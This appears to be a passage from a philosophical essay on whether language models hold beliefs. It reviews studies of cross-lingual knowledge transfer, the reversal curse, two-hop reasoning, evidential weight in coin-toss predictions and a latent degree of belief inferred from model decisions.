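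These researchers tested finished models, so they couldn't be sure which language a model had learned a fact in. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on two languages, and inserted documents about each invented fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then estimated how much each exposure had helped:

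accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

The transfer score is 100 × β_B/β_A, where β_A is the gain in accuracy from one more document in language A, the language of the questions, and β_B is the gain from one more document in the other language. For questions in English, the score would be 100% if an extra Arabic document about Cultramive helped the model as much as an extra English one, and 0% if it didn't help at all.

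A model with 360 million weights scored 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion weights scored 5.9% for English and Arabic. So the models transferred almost nothing they learned in one language to the other.

English and Arabic differ in many ways, any of which might be responsible. Gaber and colleagues therefore trained a model on two copies of English. The copies had the same grammar and vocabulary but used separate tokens, so nothing in the input indicated that "bicycle" in one copy matched "bicycle" in the other. The score was −2.6%, which is zero apart from noise. It stayed near zero in the larger model, and even when the two copies contained the same documents.

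The model had learned very similar patterns of representation for the two copies, but it hadn't matched up the corresponding words. It doesn't share facts between the two vocabularies, though their similarity alone might lead us to expect it to. This is surprisingly close to a real example of what relationists needed the imaginary many-eyed Flugh to illustrate.

Gaber and colleagues also created the missing connection. When they made matching tokens share half of the numbers representing them, the score rose to 82.7%, compared with 8.6% when the tokens shared a fifth. For real Arabic, they replaced each word with an English translation but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the smaller model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%. Matching Arabic words with random English ones gave only 3.0%, so the words have to match in meaning. Since 12.6% is still low, the tokens are clearly only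 part of the explanation for natural languages.

The experiment may also underestimate how well commercial models connect facts across languages. Gaber and colleagues kept translations of the same document apart, whereas a commercial model was probably trained on many translations, dictionaries and bilingual web pages. But when they mixed English and Arabic words within the same documents, the score rose only to 2.2%.

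In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed real facts from the training text in one language. They further trained a model that had learned English on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the people and places in their test. The test, in Persian, required choosing among five similar answers. The model was right 32.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a model trained on all the Persian text and 26.0% for the original model, which was trained on none of it.

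Some of this small improvement seems to come from English. The model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts that it got right in English, and on 24.4% of those that it got wrong. The original model's figures for the same two groups were 27.5% and 24.1%, so the difference is probably not just because the first group is easier. There was hardly any transfer for subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, but for those mentioned between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model was right in Persian on 46–51% of the facts it got right in English.

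The test was demanding because deleting every mention of Einstein also deleted his name, so the model had to recognise him from a Persian spelling it had not been trained on. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, the score fell slightly, to 28.0%. But a neutral sentence does little to help a model connect a Persian name with an English one. The low scores may therefore reflect a missing link between the names more than an inability to use a fact once that link exists.

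Larger models provide some evidence for this. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) studied five models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested local knowledge from around the world, for example by asking in English about a Serbian monastery. A model was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question was in the same script as the language the knowledge came from. Once they controlled for script and for how well the model understood the language of the question, they found no significant difference based on whether the two languages were related or even the same.

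They then wrote the key name in its original language at the beginning of the model's reasoning, which supplied the identity the model might have been missing. Across three models, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between the two kinds of question fell from 6.6 points to 4.1. So the model had stored some of the facts but couldn't retrieve them from the foreign spelling. But most of the gap remained, and even with the original name, Qwen3-235B answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly.

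### The reversal curse

A model can fail to connect two uses of the same name in the same language. A model trained on the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" will learn to answer "Mary Stone" when asked for Tom Smith's wife, but it may be unable to say who Mary Stone's husband is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the *reversal curse* in 2023 and summarised it as models trained on "A is B" failing to learn "B is A".

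*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always produce something that follows from it. If a training text has the form A*R*B, the reversed fact is B*R*⁻¹A, where *R*⁻¹ is the inverse relation, such as "husband of" for "wife of". "Anna is a dentist" doesn't imply that any given dentist is Anna, so a model that fails to draw that conclusion has made no mistake.

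When one sentence about Tom and Mary is a proper inverse of the other, both represent the same marriage. On most theories of content, someone who believes one already believes the other, or needs only a trivial step to get there. Mary Stone has only one name here, so failing to connect the two sentences is more like Peter's mistake about Paderewski, which also involves a single name, than like the stargazer's.

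The effect persists in much newer models, although it is weaker. Calderon and colleagues asked models, for instance, where the band Oasis played their first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 could immediately recall 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia article, and 74% when the question reversed it. Written reasoning reduced this nine-point gap to two points. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, have since had several successors, so the gap may be smaller today. Popular facts also appear in both orders in many places, which makes it harder to see what a model can do with a fact it has read in only one order.

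When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. They conclude that models learn the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Another explanation is that the models used the fact in its original direction. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can start from Oasis, retrieve the Boardwalk club and match it to the question. Recognising the right answer is therefore good evidence that the fact is stored, but weaker evidence that it is stored in both directions.

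### Reversal as a binding failure

Binding information means combining pieces from different parts of a system into a representation of one thing. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that models fail at reversal because they don't bind what they represent about an entity when it is the subject of a sentence to what they represent about it when it is the object.

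They began by replacing the name of each person or other entity with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stood for it directly. They then trained ordinary transformers on invented facts about these entities. For one group of entities, the training data included every fact in both directions, so the models had plenty of opportunity to learn the general rule. For another group, it included only one direction of each fact, and they tested whether the models could produce the other.

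Wang and Sun measured success by the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the right answer in the model's ranking. A model scores 1 if the right answer is always first and 0.5 if it is always second. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.975, depending on the number of layers and entities, so the design of a transformer does not make reversal impossible.

They then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. When they trained transformers with standard next-token prediction, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0%. This happened with models of different depths, and whether or not a token had the same embedding as input and output.

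Wang and Sun propose two causes, the first of which they call *inconsistency*. When a model reads "Tom Smith's wife is", its lower layers combine "Tom" and "Smith" into a representation of Tom. When it is about to produce the name "Mary Stone", its upper layers form a representation of Mary suited to choosing the next word. But to answer a question about Mary's husband, the model has to start from the representation its lower layers build when it reads her name. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may never have connected that representation with Tom.

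The second cause, *entanglement*, arises because a model can't adjust its representation of one person directly. It can only adjust the weights that turn names into representations, and different names use some of the same weights. Suppose a layer represents two people as *a* and *b*, where

*a* = Σ αᵢ*v*ᵢ and *b* = Σ βᵢ*v*ᵢ

The lists of numbers *v*ᵢ are weights that both people share. The numbers αᵢ measure how strongly the first person's name activates each unit in the layer, and the βᵢ do the same for the second. Let *g*ₐ be the direction in which changing *a* would most reduce the model's error, and *g*_b the corresponding direction for *b*. If we hold the α's and β's fixed, one step of training changes *a* by

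Δ*a* = η‖α‖² *g*ₐ + η(α · β) *g*_b

where η is the size of the step. The first term is the change that *a* needs. The second is a change meant for *b*, and its size depends on how much the two names overlap.

For example, let α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1). Then ‖α‖² = 2 and α · β = 1, so *a* receives its own correction and the correction for *b* in a 2:1 ratio. If the names activated different units, α · β would be 0 and there would be no interference. In a real model, learning something about Tom Smith could therefore slightly alter what the model represents about Tom Stone, although the two men share only a first name.

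To test the idea about inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a model predicts a representation instead of a word. The lower part of their model turned each name into a representation, and the upper part predicted the representation that the lower part would give the answer. Mary therefore had the same representation whether she was the subject or the object. This restored the model's ability to reverse facts, with a score of 0.864 when each part had one layer.

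Performance fell to 0.230 in the deepest version, and fell further when more entities shared each part of a name. Both results fit the entanglement account, which predicts that interference should build up from layer to layer and increase with overlap. Wang and Sun then replaced part of the lower section with a *memory layer*, which has a very large number of units but activates only a few for each name, so different names hardly overlap. Scores improved considerably, but a memory layer didn't help an ordinary transformer, which suggests consistency has to come first.

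The experiments show that enforcing a common representation is enough to remove the reversal curse in small models with artificial names. They don't prove that inconsistency causes the curse in a commercial model. Wang and Sun also had to specify where in the model's layers each entity was represented, which would be hard to do for every concept in ordinary text.

Wang and Sun's memory layer works because each name in the experiment belongs to exactly one entity and each entity has exactly one name. They say it would impede learning where there are synonyms. A model built this way might reverse every fact about Hesperus, but it would have more difficulty connecting those facts with Phosphorus.

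### One fact or two entries?

Other researchers have overcome the reversal curse by changing the training method or the data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training data of a model with a billion weights, which then answered half of the reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. But a model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned each one separately rather than connected them.

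*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looks inside models trained with two methods that hide some words in a sentence and require the model to recover them. The first method uses a model that reads text on both sides of the gap. The second gives an ordinary language model a sentence with gaps, followed by the complete sentence. On facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", the first method produced 86.4% accuracy on reversed questions and the second produced 45.0%. When the experimenters never hid the celebrity's name, so the model never had to recover it from the description, accuracy was 0%. The models apparently needed practice at predicting in the reverse direction, which suggests that they weren't deriving one direction from the other.

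Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared a model's activations just before it completed a fact with those just before it completed the reverse. These should differ somewhat, because the model is about to produce a different word in each case. But on the whole, a fact was no closer to its own reverse than to an unrelated fact, although we might expect it to be closer if a single record lay behind both. A linear probe also found nothing distinctive about the step from a fact to its reverse. That step looked just like the step to an unrelated fact in the ordinary language model, and like the step to another fact about the same person in the model that reads in both directions.

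They conclude that the models probably store two entries, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. If they are right, the models have one content and two entries for it. Whether we should also count two belief-like states depends on whether the entries play separate roles. There is some evidence that they can, since Wang and Sun cite a 2024 finding by Jun-Yu Ma and colleagues that editing a fact in a model didn't update the reverse.

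### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

Models behave quite differently when the same facts are in their context instead of their weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on thousands of sentences about the fictional celebrities or placed all the sentences in its context. With the sentences in its context, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After training, its accuracy was close to zero because it always chose a name that had been an answer during training.

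The contrast was smaller in their other tests, including comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". When the facts belonged to a larger system of categories and properties, training alone produced some correct reversals. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can infer in more than one way that eagles are birds. To improve the results of training, Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions, including reversals, from the facts in its context, and then added those conclusions to the training data. This worked well, but the trained model may simply have learned the reversed facts as additional facts.

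Two-step questions test coordination more directly, because they require a model to combine two facts about one person. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as these:

1. Russ is married to Hay.
2. Hay was born in a city called Showing.

The researchers then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the individual facts, and usually gave the right answer when they could write out the steps. But when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included hundreds of examples of two-step answers about other people.

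Balesni and colleagues considered whether a model might store the two facts in the wrong order. Information passes through the layers once, so the model has to identify Hay before it can look up her birthplace. They forced the facts about marriages into earlier layers than the facts about birthplaces, but this made no difference. Training the model to represent Hay partway through the calculation didn't help either.

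The models did sometimes answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the context, or when one fact was invented and the other came from their original training. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across many such questions, about 20% of the immediate answers were right, well above chance.

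Their tentative explanation resembles Wang and Sun's. A model that learns that Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use "Hay" as an input. To answer a two-step question, the model must use the output of one memory as the input to another, and the two may not have the same form. Writing "Hay" down solves this because the name becomes part of the text that the model reads. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the model can combine two facts when only one of them comes from its original training.

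If two states are the same belief only when they have the same content and are coordinated, these results show that we need to specify where the states are. A model's states about Hay can be coordinated when both facts are in its context but uncoordinated when it has to retrieve them from its weights. Written reasoning can hide this difference because it lets the model reach the same answers in either case.

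More recent models are better at combining stored facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports tests with questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", which models had to answer without writing any steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The questions use well-known facts that probably appeared many times and in many forms in the models' training data. The results therefore don't show whether the same models could combine two facts that each appeared in a single setting, as GPT-4o failed to do.

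## How a belief state responds to evidence and guides decisions

To work out where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to treat two of its states as being about one person. Beliefs also change when new evidence comes in and, together with what their owner wants, lead to decisions. The colleague who moved the office party indoors, then outside again when the forecast changed, had a state that did both, unlike the colleague who left his laundry on the line.

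If a belief is defined partly by how it responds to evidence and guides decisions, two states that represent the same thing might still be different beliefs if they differ in either respect.

### Beliefs as roles

According to *functionalism*, a mental state's kind depends on the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this role as the state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. In a simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop, and wincing. On this view, a Martian with a silicon state that played the same role would be in pain. Similarly, two language models could share a belief even if they stored it in completely different numbers.

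A state's role, meaning its causes and effects, can distinguish belief from other attitudes. Block points out in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that believing you will win the lottery leads to test-driving a Ferrari, whereas merely wanting to win doesn't. Many functionalists think that roles also determine *what* someone believes. On their view, a state is the belief that it will snow tomorrow because its causes and effects match the logical and practical relations of that proposition. For example, a forecast of snow strengthens the belief, and the belief leads people to conclude that the roads will be slippery.

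What a belief leads someone to do depends on her other mental states. David Lewis therefore proposed defining all the states in a psychological theory together. We write down what the theory implies about them and replace their names with variables:

∃*x*∃*y*∃*z* (injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z* and wincing)

In the full theory, *x* would be pain, *y* the belief that something is wrong and *z* the desire for the pain to stop. The definition contains no words for mental states, so it isn't circular. But it defines each state partly by its relations to the others, which causes a problem when we compare different people.

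### If every connection counts

If every connection a mental state has helps determine which state it is, hardly any two thinkers ever share a belief. This is the *holism objection*, which Block illustrates with a small difference. Suppose you say "darn" when you are in pain and I say "damn". A theory of the whole mind has to include this difference because it can matter psychologically. For example, someone might have a policy of saying one and not the other. Your pain then has a different role from mine, and so do your desire to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with that desire. We end up with no mental states in common.

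A single thinker has the same problem over time. Suppose I accept that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later reject it. My inferences have changed, so what I now reject isn't quite what I used to accept, and I seem not to have changed my mind about anything. This matters because experiments on how models revise beliefs assume that something stays the same during the revision.

The objection also threatens psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink from it. If no two people share that belief, the generalisation is useless. Block replies that many psychological laws needn't mention particular beliefs. For example, it may be a law that anyone who has a goal and believes an action is necessary to achieve it will try to perform that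 action, whatever the goal and the action are.

We could also reply that only some connections count. Perhaps inferring "unmarried" from "bachelor" is part of what it is to think about bachelors, while inferring "dislikes commitment" isn't. Nobody has found a generally accepted principle for drawing this line. But as Block says, this doesn't show that every connection counts, just as the lack of an exact number of hairs at which baldness begins doesn't show that everyone is bald.

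Lewis suggested that a state needs only *most* of the connections in its definition. For example, if three inferences are closely linked to the word "if", someone might mean "if" by the word as long as she accepts any two. People could then disagree about one inference and still mean the same thing. But looser definitions are more likely to fit more than one state.

Others replace sameness with similarity, as Stich does for content. Block grants that supporters of this approach haven't specified the dimensions of similarity. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) proposes measuring similarity between words by how close their vectors are in a language model. That makes similarity precise, but we can't tell from a single distance whether two believers would revise their beliefs or act in the same way.

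The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that similarity between beliefs seems to presuppose the shared meanings that holists deny. Two people may appear to have similar beliefs about cats because both think that cats are mammals, but they share that belief only if they mean the same thing by "mammal". One answer is to match beliefs by what they refer to before comparing their roles. The two people's beliefs about cats could then count as similar because most of them are true under the same conditions.

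An experiment can fix what the states are about, such as the next toss of a particular coin, and then compare how they respond to evidence and guide action. These are good connections to compare because any functional account of belief will include them. We can ignore differences like the one between "damn" and "darn".

### The same prediction from different evidence

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of landing heads, and an observer initially regards every possible value as equally likely. If she then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability she should give to heads on the next toss is

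*p* = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After one head in two tosses, *p* = 2/4 = 0.5. After twenty heads in forty tosses, *p* = 21/42, which is also 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first probability rises to 3/5 = 0.60, but the second rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51. Before that toss, the two observers would have given the same answer based on different amounts of evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models show this difference. They call the current prediction the "content" of a belief, which is narrower than what philosophers usually mean by content. They contrast it with the belief's *evidential weight*, which is how many new observations the prediction counts for. For an ideal observer, this weight is the number of tosses she has seen.

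To measure the weight, Li and colleagues gave models evidence with different proportions of heads, π, and then added *m* new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They then fitted the equation

*p* = *c* + *a*π + *S*κ

Here *p* is the prediction after the new tosses and *c* is a constant. The number *a* measures how much the prediction still depends on the old evidence, and *S* measures how much it depends on the new evidence. The weight is

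*w* = *m* · *a*/*S*

An ideal observer who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so *w* = 16 × 64/16 = 64, the number of earlier tosses. If a model had *a* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.4, its old evidence would be worth only 16 × 0.5/0.4 = 20 tosses. Because *w* depends on the ratio of *a* to *S*, it isn't affected if a model states all its probabilities too close to 0.5.

Li and colleagues produced predictions by six routes:

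| Route | What the model receives | Weight for an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Every toss in order | Number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads and tails | Number of tosses |
| Told rate | A source's report of the probability of heads, with the source's past accuracy | Depends on the source |
| Instruction | An instruction to assume a certain probability | Unlimited |
| Steering | A record, with a change to the model's activations | Same as the record |
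| Transplant | A short record, with some activations copied from a longer one | Same as the longer record |

They used two readouts, which are ways of getting an answer from a state. The *continuation* is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the text. The *estimate* is its answer when asked either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads is on the next toss. An ideal observer's continuation and both forms of its estimate would match.

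The smallest models didn't use the same evidence for both their continuations and their estimates. When Llama-3.1-8B read a record of 64 tosses, its continuation followed the proportion of heads with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means following it exactly and 0 means ignoring it. Its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses had a slope of 0.02. When a source told the model the rate, the pattern reversed, with a slope of 0.01 for the continuation and 0.99 for the estimate. If we looked only at the model's estimates, it might seem to hold the same belief after reading two different records. The same might happen with two different told rates if we looked only at its continuations.

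The two readouts were closer together in larger models. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.97, but the model counted the heads correctly only 7% of the time when asked.

### What 64 tosses are worth

A record of 64 tosses and a summary of the same tosses contain the same evidence about the coin. Li and colleagues tested whether six models with 8 to 32 billion weights treated the two alike. They selected pairs of records and summaries for which a model's estimates of the probability of heads on the next toss were within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when they followed a summary as when they followed a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far when they followed a record. Only in Qwen3-32B did they move it about equally far in both cases.

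They then measured weights in these six models and three larger ones, with up to 397 billion weights. All nine were *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Record, heads in next 100 | Summary, heads in next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
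| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Sixty-four tosses should count as 64, whether a model is given a record or a summary of them. Across the nine models, they counted as between 20 and 53 tosses when given as a record and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 on average than the smallest, although the three largest gave a record and a summary similar weights when asked about the next toss.

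The wording of the question affected other routes too. After a source told Llama-3.1-8B the rate of heads, sixteen new tosses didn't change its estimate of the number of heads in a hundred tosses at all. When the question was about the next toss, the model gave the same report as much weight as 54 observations.

The weight we give a report should also depend on how reliable its source is. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports a probability of 0.25, and we would guess 0.5 if we thought the source was wrong. Our prediction should be 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.26. For a source that is right only 55% of the time, it should be about 0.36. We should also abandon the report if later tosses clearly contradict it. Of the six smaller models, only Qwen3-32B both gave less weight to the less reliable source and abandoned the source's report when the evidence contradicted it.

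Before testing the three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues recorded seven predictions based on the smaller models. They predicted that the question and the form of the evidence would affect how much weight the evidence received, which held in five of six cases. Their more specific predictions about the pattern held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate. We can therefore be more confident that the question and the form of the evidence matter than about how they will affect the weight in a new model.

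### Where the weight comes from

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the probability again each time they answer, using the text they can attend to, rather than keeping a count of their evidence. On their account, the weight depends on what the model recovers from that text. In one test, the researchers prevented the later parts of Llama-3.1-8B's calculation from attending to the first 48 tosses in a record of 64. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so a stored count could have survived. But the record kept only 34% of its influence on the prediction and 29% of its weight.

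Li and colleagues also found no stored count when they transplanted activations in Qwen3.8-27B. After they copied activations from the end of a 64-toss record to the end of an eight-toss record, the model still treated the short record as worth about two tosses, compared with 21 for the long one. A count could still be stored elsewhere or in a more complicated form.

Researchers can also test the proposal with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers they add to a model's activations to change its output. Li and colleagues made one from the average difference between activations after records with 75% heads and after records with 25% heads. They added it once, near the end of a record of sixteen tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference in the records would have. But after sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained, compared with 42%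 of the difference in predictions produced by real records. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were at most 24% and 43%.

The whole change remained when a passage about a town library replaced the new tosses, so reading more text was not enough to make it fade. This fits the proposal that the model looks back for evidence, because the steering vector had changed the prediction without adding any tosses to the text.

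But in Qwen3.8-27B, 34–61% of the change from steering remained after sixteen new tosses, compared with 29% of the change from real records. Three-quarters of this model's layers carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens. That may explain the difference, but the model is also newer than the other two, and Li and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

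Written reasoning largely corrected how much weight the models gave to the tosses. When Li and colleagues let three models reason before answering, the models weighted 64 tosses as if there were between 58 and 67, whether the tosses came as a record or a summary. The models usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the totals. They relied on these written numbers even when the numbers were wrong. For example, one model counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27, and answered 41% when the correct answer was 42%.

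The commercial models tested were much closer to an ideal observer than most of the open-weight ones. Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as if they were 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as if they were 66, whether they came as a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol treated a record as 67 to 72 tosses but a summary as only 39 to 49. Reasoning was off for GPT-6 Sol and almost always absent for Gemini 4 Argon, but nobody can switch it off completely in Claude Opus 5.5. We therefore can't assume that language models in general fail to keep track of evidence.

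### Could evidential weight be part of content?

Someone who thinks that content alone distinguishes beliefs could object that Li and colleagues have left most of the content out. An observer doesn't only represent that heads has a probability of 0.5. She also has a degree of confidence in every possible value θ of the coin's bias. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, this confidence is proportional to

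θ^*k* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *k*)

After one head in two tosses, she should be about 30% confident that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6. After twenty heads in forty tosses, she should be about 80% confident. She makes the same prediction in both cases but represents the coin differently. This difference in what she represents is enough to explain why she revises one prediction more than the other.

This reply works well for an ideal observer, but it is harder to apply to the models that Li and colleagues tested. If a state's content were a single distribution over possible biases, that distribution would determine the answers to both questions and how they should change. But Qwen3-32B gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 128 observations when asked about the next hundred tosses, and of 42 when asked about the next one. We would have to say that the model had a different distribution for each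 question.

A model's response to new evidence can also depend on where that evidence appears in the text. The prompts described the coin as having a fixed probability of heads, so the position of a toss shouldn't matter. But when Li and colleagues added sixteen tosses to the same line as the old record, the tosses had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's continuation. When the same tosses were on a new line, the continuation responded with a slope of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for an ideal observer. No distribution over a fixed bias could explain both results, since the old evidence was the same in each case.

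We could add more to the content, such as a suspicion that the coin changes whenever a new line begins, but our only reason would be how the model revised its predictions. We would then be using the state's role to determine its content, so the content view would no longer be a real alternative to the functional one. An independent measure would help, such as a probe that detected the whole distribution from the activations and predicted later revisions.

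The content view works better for models that reason in writing, because they then make the same revisions when given the same counts, whatever form the evidence came in. So whether content is enough to explain how a state responds to evidence depends partly on how coherent the system is.

A further question is whether a difference in weight makes two states different beliefs. Li and colleagues count two states as the same belief only if every readout gives matching answers for both, before and after they receive the same new evidence. Taken literally, this criterion is strict enough to be open to the holism objection, since even rewording a record changes a model's answers slightly. In practice, they allow differences up to the size that rewording produces. Their criterion thus becomes a measure of similarity with a definite threshold, which Block found missing from earlier proposals, but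 they provide this only for beliefs about a coin.

Even so, we don't usually count beliefs this way. Someone who reads a second forecast may become surer that it will rain, but we would normally say that she holds the same belief more firmly. It seems better to say that a belief's weight can change while the belief stays the same. The criterion is still useful for deciding whether one state can replace another. For example, if a model's memory system replaces a long record with a summary, the user needs the model to respond to new evidence as it would have with the record.

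### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model has one belief about whether a patient is ill, that belief should affect everything from the probability it states to its advice about testing. In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder argues that a system can be predictable without having beliefs, because we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing sufficiently strange beliefs and desires. We therefore need a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs should relate to its actions.

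Smolin and Wilder build such a standard into the hidden number, *z*, that they infer from a model's answers about a case and interpret as its degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision, they assume

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief must make "yes" more likely. The ratio of α to β sets the threshold at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the decisions change around it.

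For example, if α = ln 3 and β = 1, the threshold is *z* = 0.25. At *z* = 0.4, the model would say "yes" two-thirds of the time. If we multiply both α and β by four, the threshold is still 0.25, but the model would say "yes" about 94% of the time at *z* = 0.4. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' decisions depended only loosely on *z*, while stronger models' decisions came closer to following a sharp threshold.

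They tested nine models in three domains. In the first, the model judged whether a patient in an American health survey had chronic kidney disease. The second was the party game Werewolf, where players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The model read a transcript from one player's point of view and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about two versions of a social science experiment and predicted which would produce the higher average result.

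Of the sixteen answers per case, one was a numerical probability and two were multiple-choice judgments of likelihood. The other thirteen were decisions. One was a simple recommendation or vote, and the other twelve were split equally among three equivalent forms: a probability threshold, a bet and a comparison of how bad the two possible errors are. For instance, a model should say "yes" at a probability of one in three or more whether it is given that threshold directly, told that a correct "yes" wins two points and a wrong one loses one, or told that missing a true case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

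Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on some cases and tested it on others. They inferred *z* from a model's judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, and also inferred *z* from decisions to predict judgments. For highly capable models, *z* explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers being predicted. Accuracy generally rose with overall capability. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

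A successful prediction might only show that Smolin and Wilder had learned how a particular model behaves in a particular task. They therefore also fitted the equation to all but one form of decision and used it to predict answers to the remaining form. They did the same with domains, fitting the equation to two and predicting answers in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, even when both the form and the domain were new, but became much less accurate for weaker models. This is some of the best evidence that the hidden number has a general role in the stronger models' decisions.

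Weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently. For example, they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. This difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which Smolin and Wilder plotted these thresholds. Even in weaker models, the answers to different forms tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the model used the same degree of belief in each form but applied a different threshold to it. The equation can still identify this common state because α and β can differ for each kind of decision.

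If *z* captures everything a model used to judge the case, the model's decisions shouldn't add any information about the truth. For example, if patients the model recommended for testing were ill more often than others with the same *z*, the model must have used information that *z* missed. Smolin and Wilder found little sign of this in highly capable models, where the average discrepancy was less than 5% of the rate at which the condition occurred.

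In their results, a single stated probability from the best models had over 90% of the predictive performance of the hidden belief *z* inferred from the full set of answers. Stated probabilities were much less informative for weaker models, and other studies have found gaps between models' stated confidence and how they act. Separate runs of a model can also reach different degrees of belief about the same case if they reason first, so *z* may belong to a particular run and not to the model as a whole.

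### What one number leaves out

Smolin and Wilder's hidden number, *z*, doesn't include evidential weight, the amount of evidence behind an estimate. An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty both have *z* = 0.5. They should make the same choice about any bet on the next toss but differ about whether to gather more evidence. Suppose a bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 0.55. One more toss would change the first observer's estimate to 0.60 or 0.40, which might lead her to accept the bet. The second observer's estimate would change only to 0.51 or 0.49, so he would decline either way and has no reason to pay to see the toss.

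None of the sixteen questions was about whether to wait for more evidence, which may be why a second hidden number didn't help. So the result doesn't show that models lack a separate representation of evidential weight. It is also compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, because Smolin and Wilder asked all their questions about a fixed set of evidence. Smolin and Wilder also let models reason before answering, whereas most of Li and colleagues' results come from immediate answers. Li and colleagues suggest that their smaller models have, at best, a separate degree of belief for each readout.

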